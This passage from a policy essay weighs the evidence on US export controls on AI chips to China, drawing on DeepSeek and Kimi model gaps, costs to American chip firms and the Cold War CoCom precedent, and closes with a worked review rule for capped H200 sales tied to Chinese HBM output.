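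The supporters were right about the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for the equivalent of 57 days. V3 was therefore a test of the weak 2022 rule. It showed that slowing the connections between chips was not enough, but it showed little about the stricter limits that came later.

Later evidence also fits Amodei's estimate better than the idea that DeepSeek had caught up. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, security, adoption and even cost. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by the spring of 2026, but was still eight months behind the US frontier.

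But the critics can point out that an eight-month lag is no longer than the one Amodei described in January 2025, even though American companies added enormous amounts of compute in between. If more chips led directly to a longer lead, the gap should have grown.

The same argument arose in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came out and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models at building web pages. A week later, it was well behind in the two governments' cyber tests. Parekh notes that Moonshot had relied on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres to train the model. So Kimi K3, like V3, was mainly evidence of a gap in the rules.

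Alibaba says it will train its next model on Chinese chips, which would be a better test of whether chip controls work. If that model is also within six months of its American rivals on private tests, the case for the controls will be much weaker.

### Effects on American companies

Early evidence on American toolmakers, including a 2024 CSIS study of thirty companies, showed little sign that the controls had hurt their business overall. Sales at Applied Materials, the largest of them, rose from $25.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $27.2 billion in 2024.

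However, stockpiling inflated those results. Applied Materials' sales to China rose from about $7.2 billion to $10.1 billion over the same period, or from 28% to 37% of its total sales, while its sales elsewhere fell by about $1.5 billion. A study that ended in 2024 would have counted Chinese factories' early purchases but missed any later drop in orders.

Other research found larger costs. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2024 that the controls had cut American suppliers' market value by $130 billion, somewhat less than Lawfare's figure. They also found that affected suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers without replacing them elsewhere, and that the suppliers' profits and employment fell. But share prices reflect what investors feared when a rule came out, and the AI boom has since made many of those fears look excessive.

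Nvidia's losses have been easier to see and absorb. It wrote off $4.5 billion in early 2025, mostly for H20 chips and supply orders it could no longer use, but by late 2026 it was taking in more than that every four days.

In November 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, estimated that losing all Chinese sales would cost American chip companies $77 billion in the first year and reduce their research spending by about a quarter. The current policy is much less harsh, and the estimate looks too pessimistic for companies that can sell everything they make. It is more relevant to makers of ordinary chips and older tools, which have fewer customers waiting.

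### What the Cold War comparison can show

CoCom limited exports to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. American Action Forum concludes that the limits delayed the bloc's progress but did not prevent it. Historians broadly agree, but disagree about how much of the delay CoCom caused.

The broadest controls were the hardest to keep. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) describes how European governments, which wanted to trade, got the lists of restricted goods cut in 1954 and 1958. Narrower limits on military technology lasted much longer.

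In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union decided to clone IBM's System/360 computers, which had reached customers in 1965. Its first clones appeared in 1972, seven years after the originals. In *Chip War* (2022), Chris Miller argues that copying kept Soviet engineers behind, because American companies had moved on by the time each copy was ready. He also blames impure materials and the lack of a consumer market. Even with archives open, it is hard to tell how much of the seven-year lag export controls caused.

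A few leaks did a lot of damage. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making submarine propellers. American officials believed this made Soviet submarines quieter. The West learned of the sales only years later.

The controls also hurt Western companies. A 1987 study by the US National Academies estimated that the American economy lost $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs because of them in 1985.

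China is a much stronger opponent than the Soviet Union was. Its companies compete for demanding customers worldwide, and Western firms earn far more from selling to China than they did from selling to the Soviets. China can also distil an American model in weeks, while the Soviets took years to clone an IBM computer. But the United States and its allies now control some steps in chipmaking more tightly than CoCom could, since only ASML makes EUV machines. Frontier AI also needs large numbers of recent chips, whereas a missile could work well with a ten-year-old one. The Cold War is therefore a better guide to what controls on chipmaking machines can do than to how far Chinese models will lag behind American ones.

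### A worked review of chip sales

If officials decide what counts as success only after they see the results, they can defend almost any policy. They would do better to state in advance the rule's aim, how they will measure success, which results would change the rule, and when they will review it. The following example uses invented thresholds for H200 sales to China. It assumes that BIS caps those sales at 200,000 chips a year, about the most Beijing was reportedly willing to let in.

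The aim is to hold down the compute available to Chinese developers through 2029. An official who wanted China to depend on American chips would need a different measure, such as Nvidia's share of new Chinese orders, and might make the opposite decision.

The measure is how much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Chinese companies produce in a year, because imported Nvidia H200 chips add to China's compute while HBM is scarce but are more likely to replace Huawei's chips once HBM is plentiful.

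Huawei's Ascend 950DT needs about 96 gigabytes of HBM and has half the computing power of an H200. That is enough to compare memory with imports:

Replacing 200,000 H200s: 400,000 Ascends × 96 gigabytes ≈ 38 million gigabytes

At 40 million gigabytes a year, Chinese HBM would therefore support only about as much compute as the capped imports. At 100 million, it would support two and a half times as much. BIS could use those two levels as its thresholds:

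| Chinese HBM, year to September 30, 2027 | Price of Huawei's chips | Decision on December 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 million gigabytes | Any | Tighten: stop issuing licences |
| 40 to 100 million gigabytes | Any | Keep the cap |
| Above 100 million gigabytes | Steady or rising | Keep the cap |
| Above 100 million gigabytes | Falling, with chips unsold | Drop the cap, but keep the performance limit |

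The price check matters because Chinese demand could grow as fast as memory production, and imports would then still add compute. Even in the last row, imports would add some compute, since an H200 is twice as powerful as the Ascend it replaces. BIS would accept that increase to take revenue from Huawei before it could expand further.

Estimates of 2026 output range from 23 million to 32 million gigabytes, partly because analysts count different things, so BIS should choose one counting method before the year begins. The thresholds are far enough apart that a 30% error couldn't turn a ban into unlimited sales. If output nearly triples, as Epoch AI's forecasts imply, it will reach about 65 million gigabytes in 2027 and the cap will stay in place.

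BIS could check the estimate by reading the accounts of CXMT, now a listed company, and by opening new Ascend chips to see whose memory is inside. It shouldn't rely on Chinese announcements, because Beijing might exaggerate production to make the controls look futile.

The rule also needs a default in case officials miss the date. If licences stopped automatically until BIS finished its review, Nvidia would press for a prompt decision rather than hope the review lapsed.

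The review should happen early if Beijing admits the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Those chips would equal three years of the cap, so BIS should count them against it and issue no new licences until the allowance catches up. If the chips entered at the start of 2027, that would take until the end of 2029.
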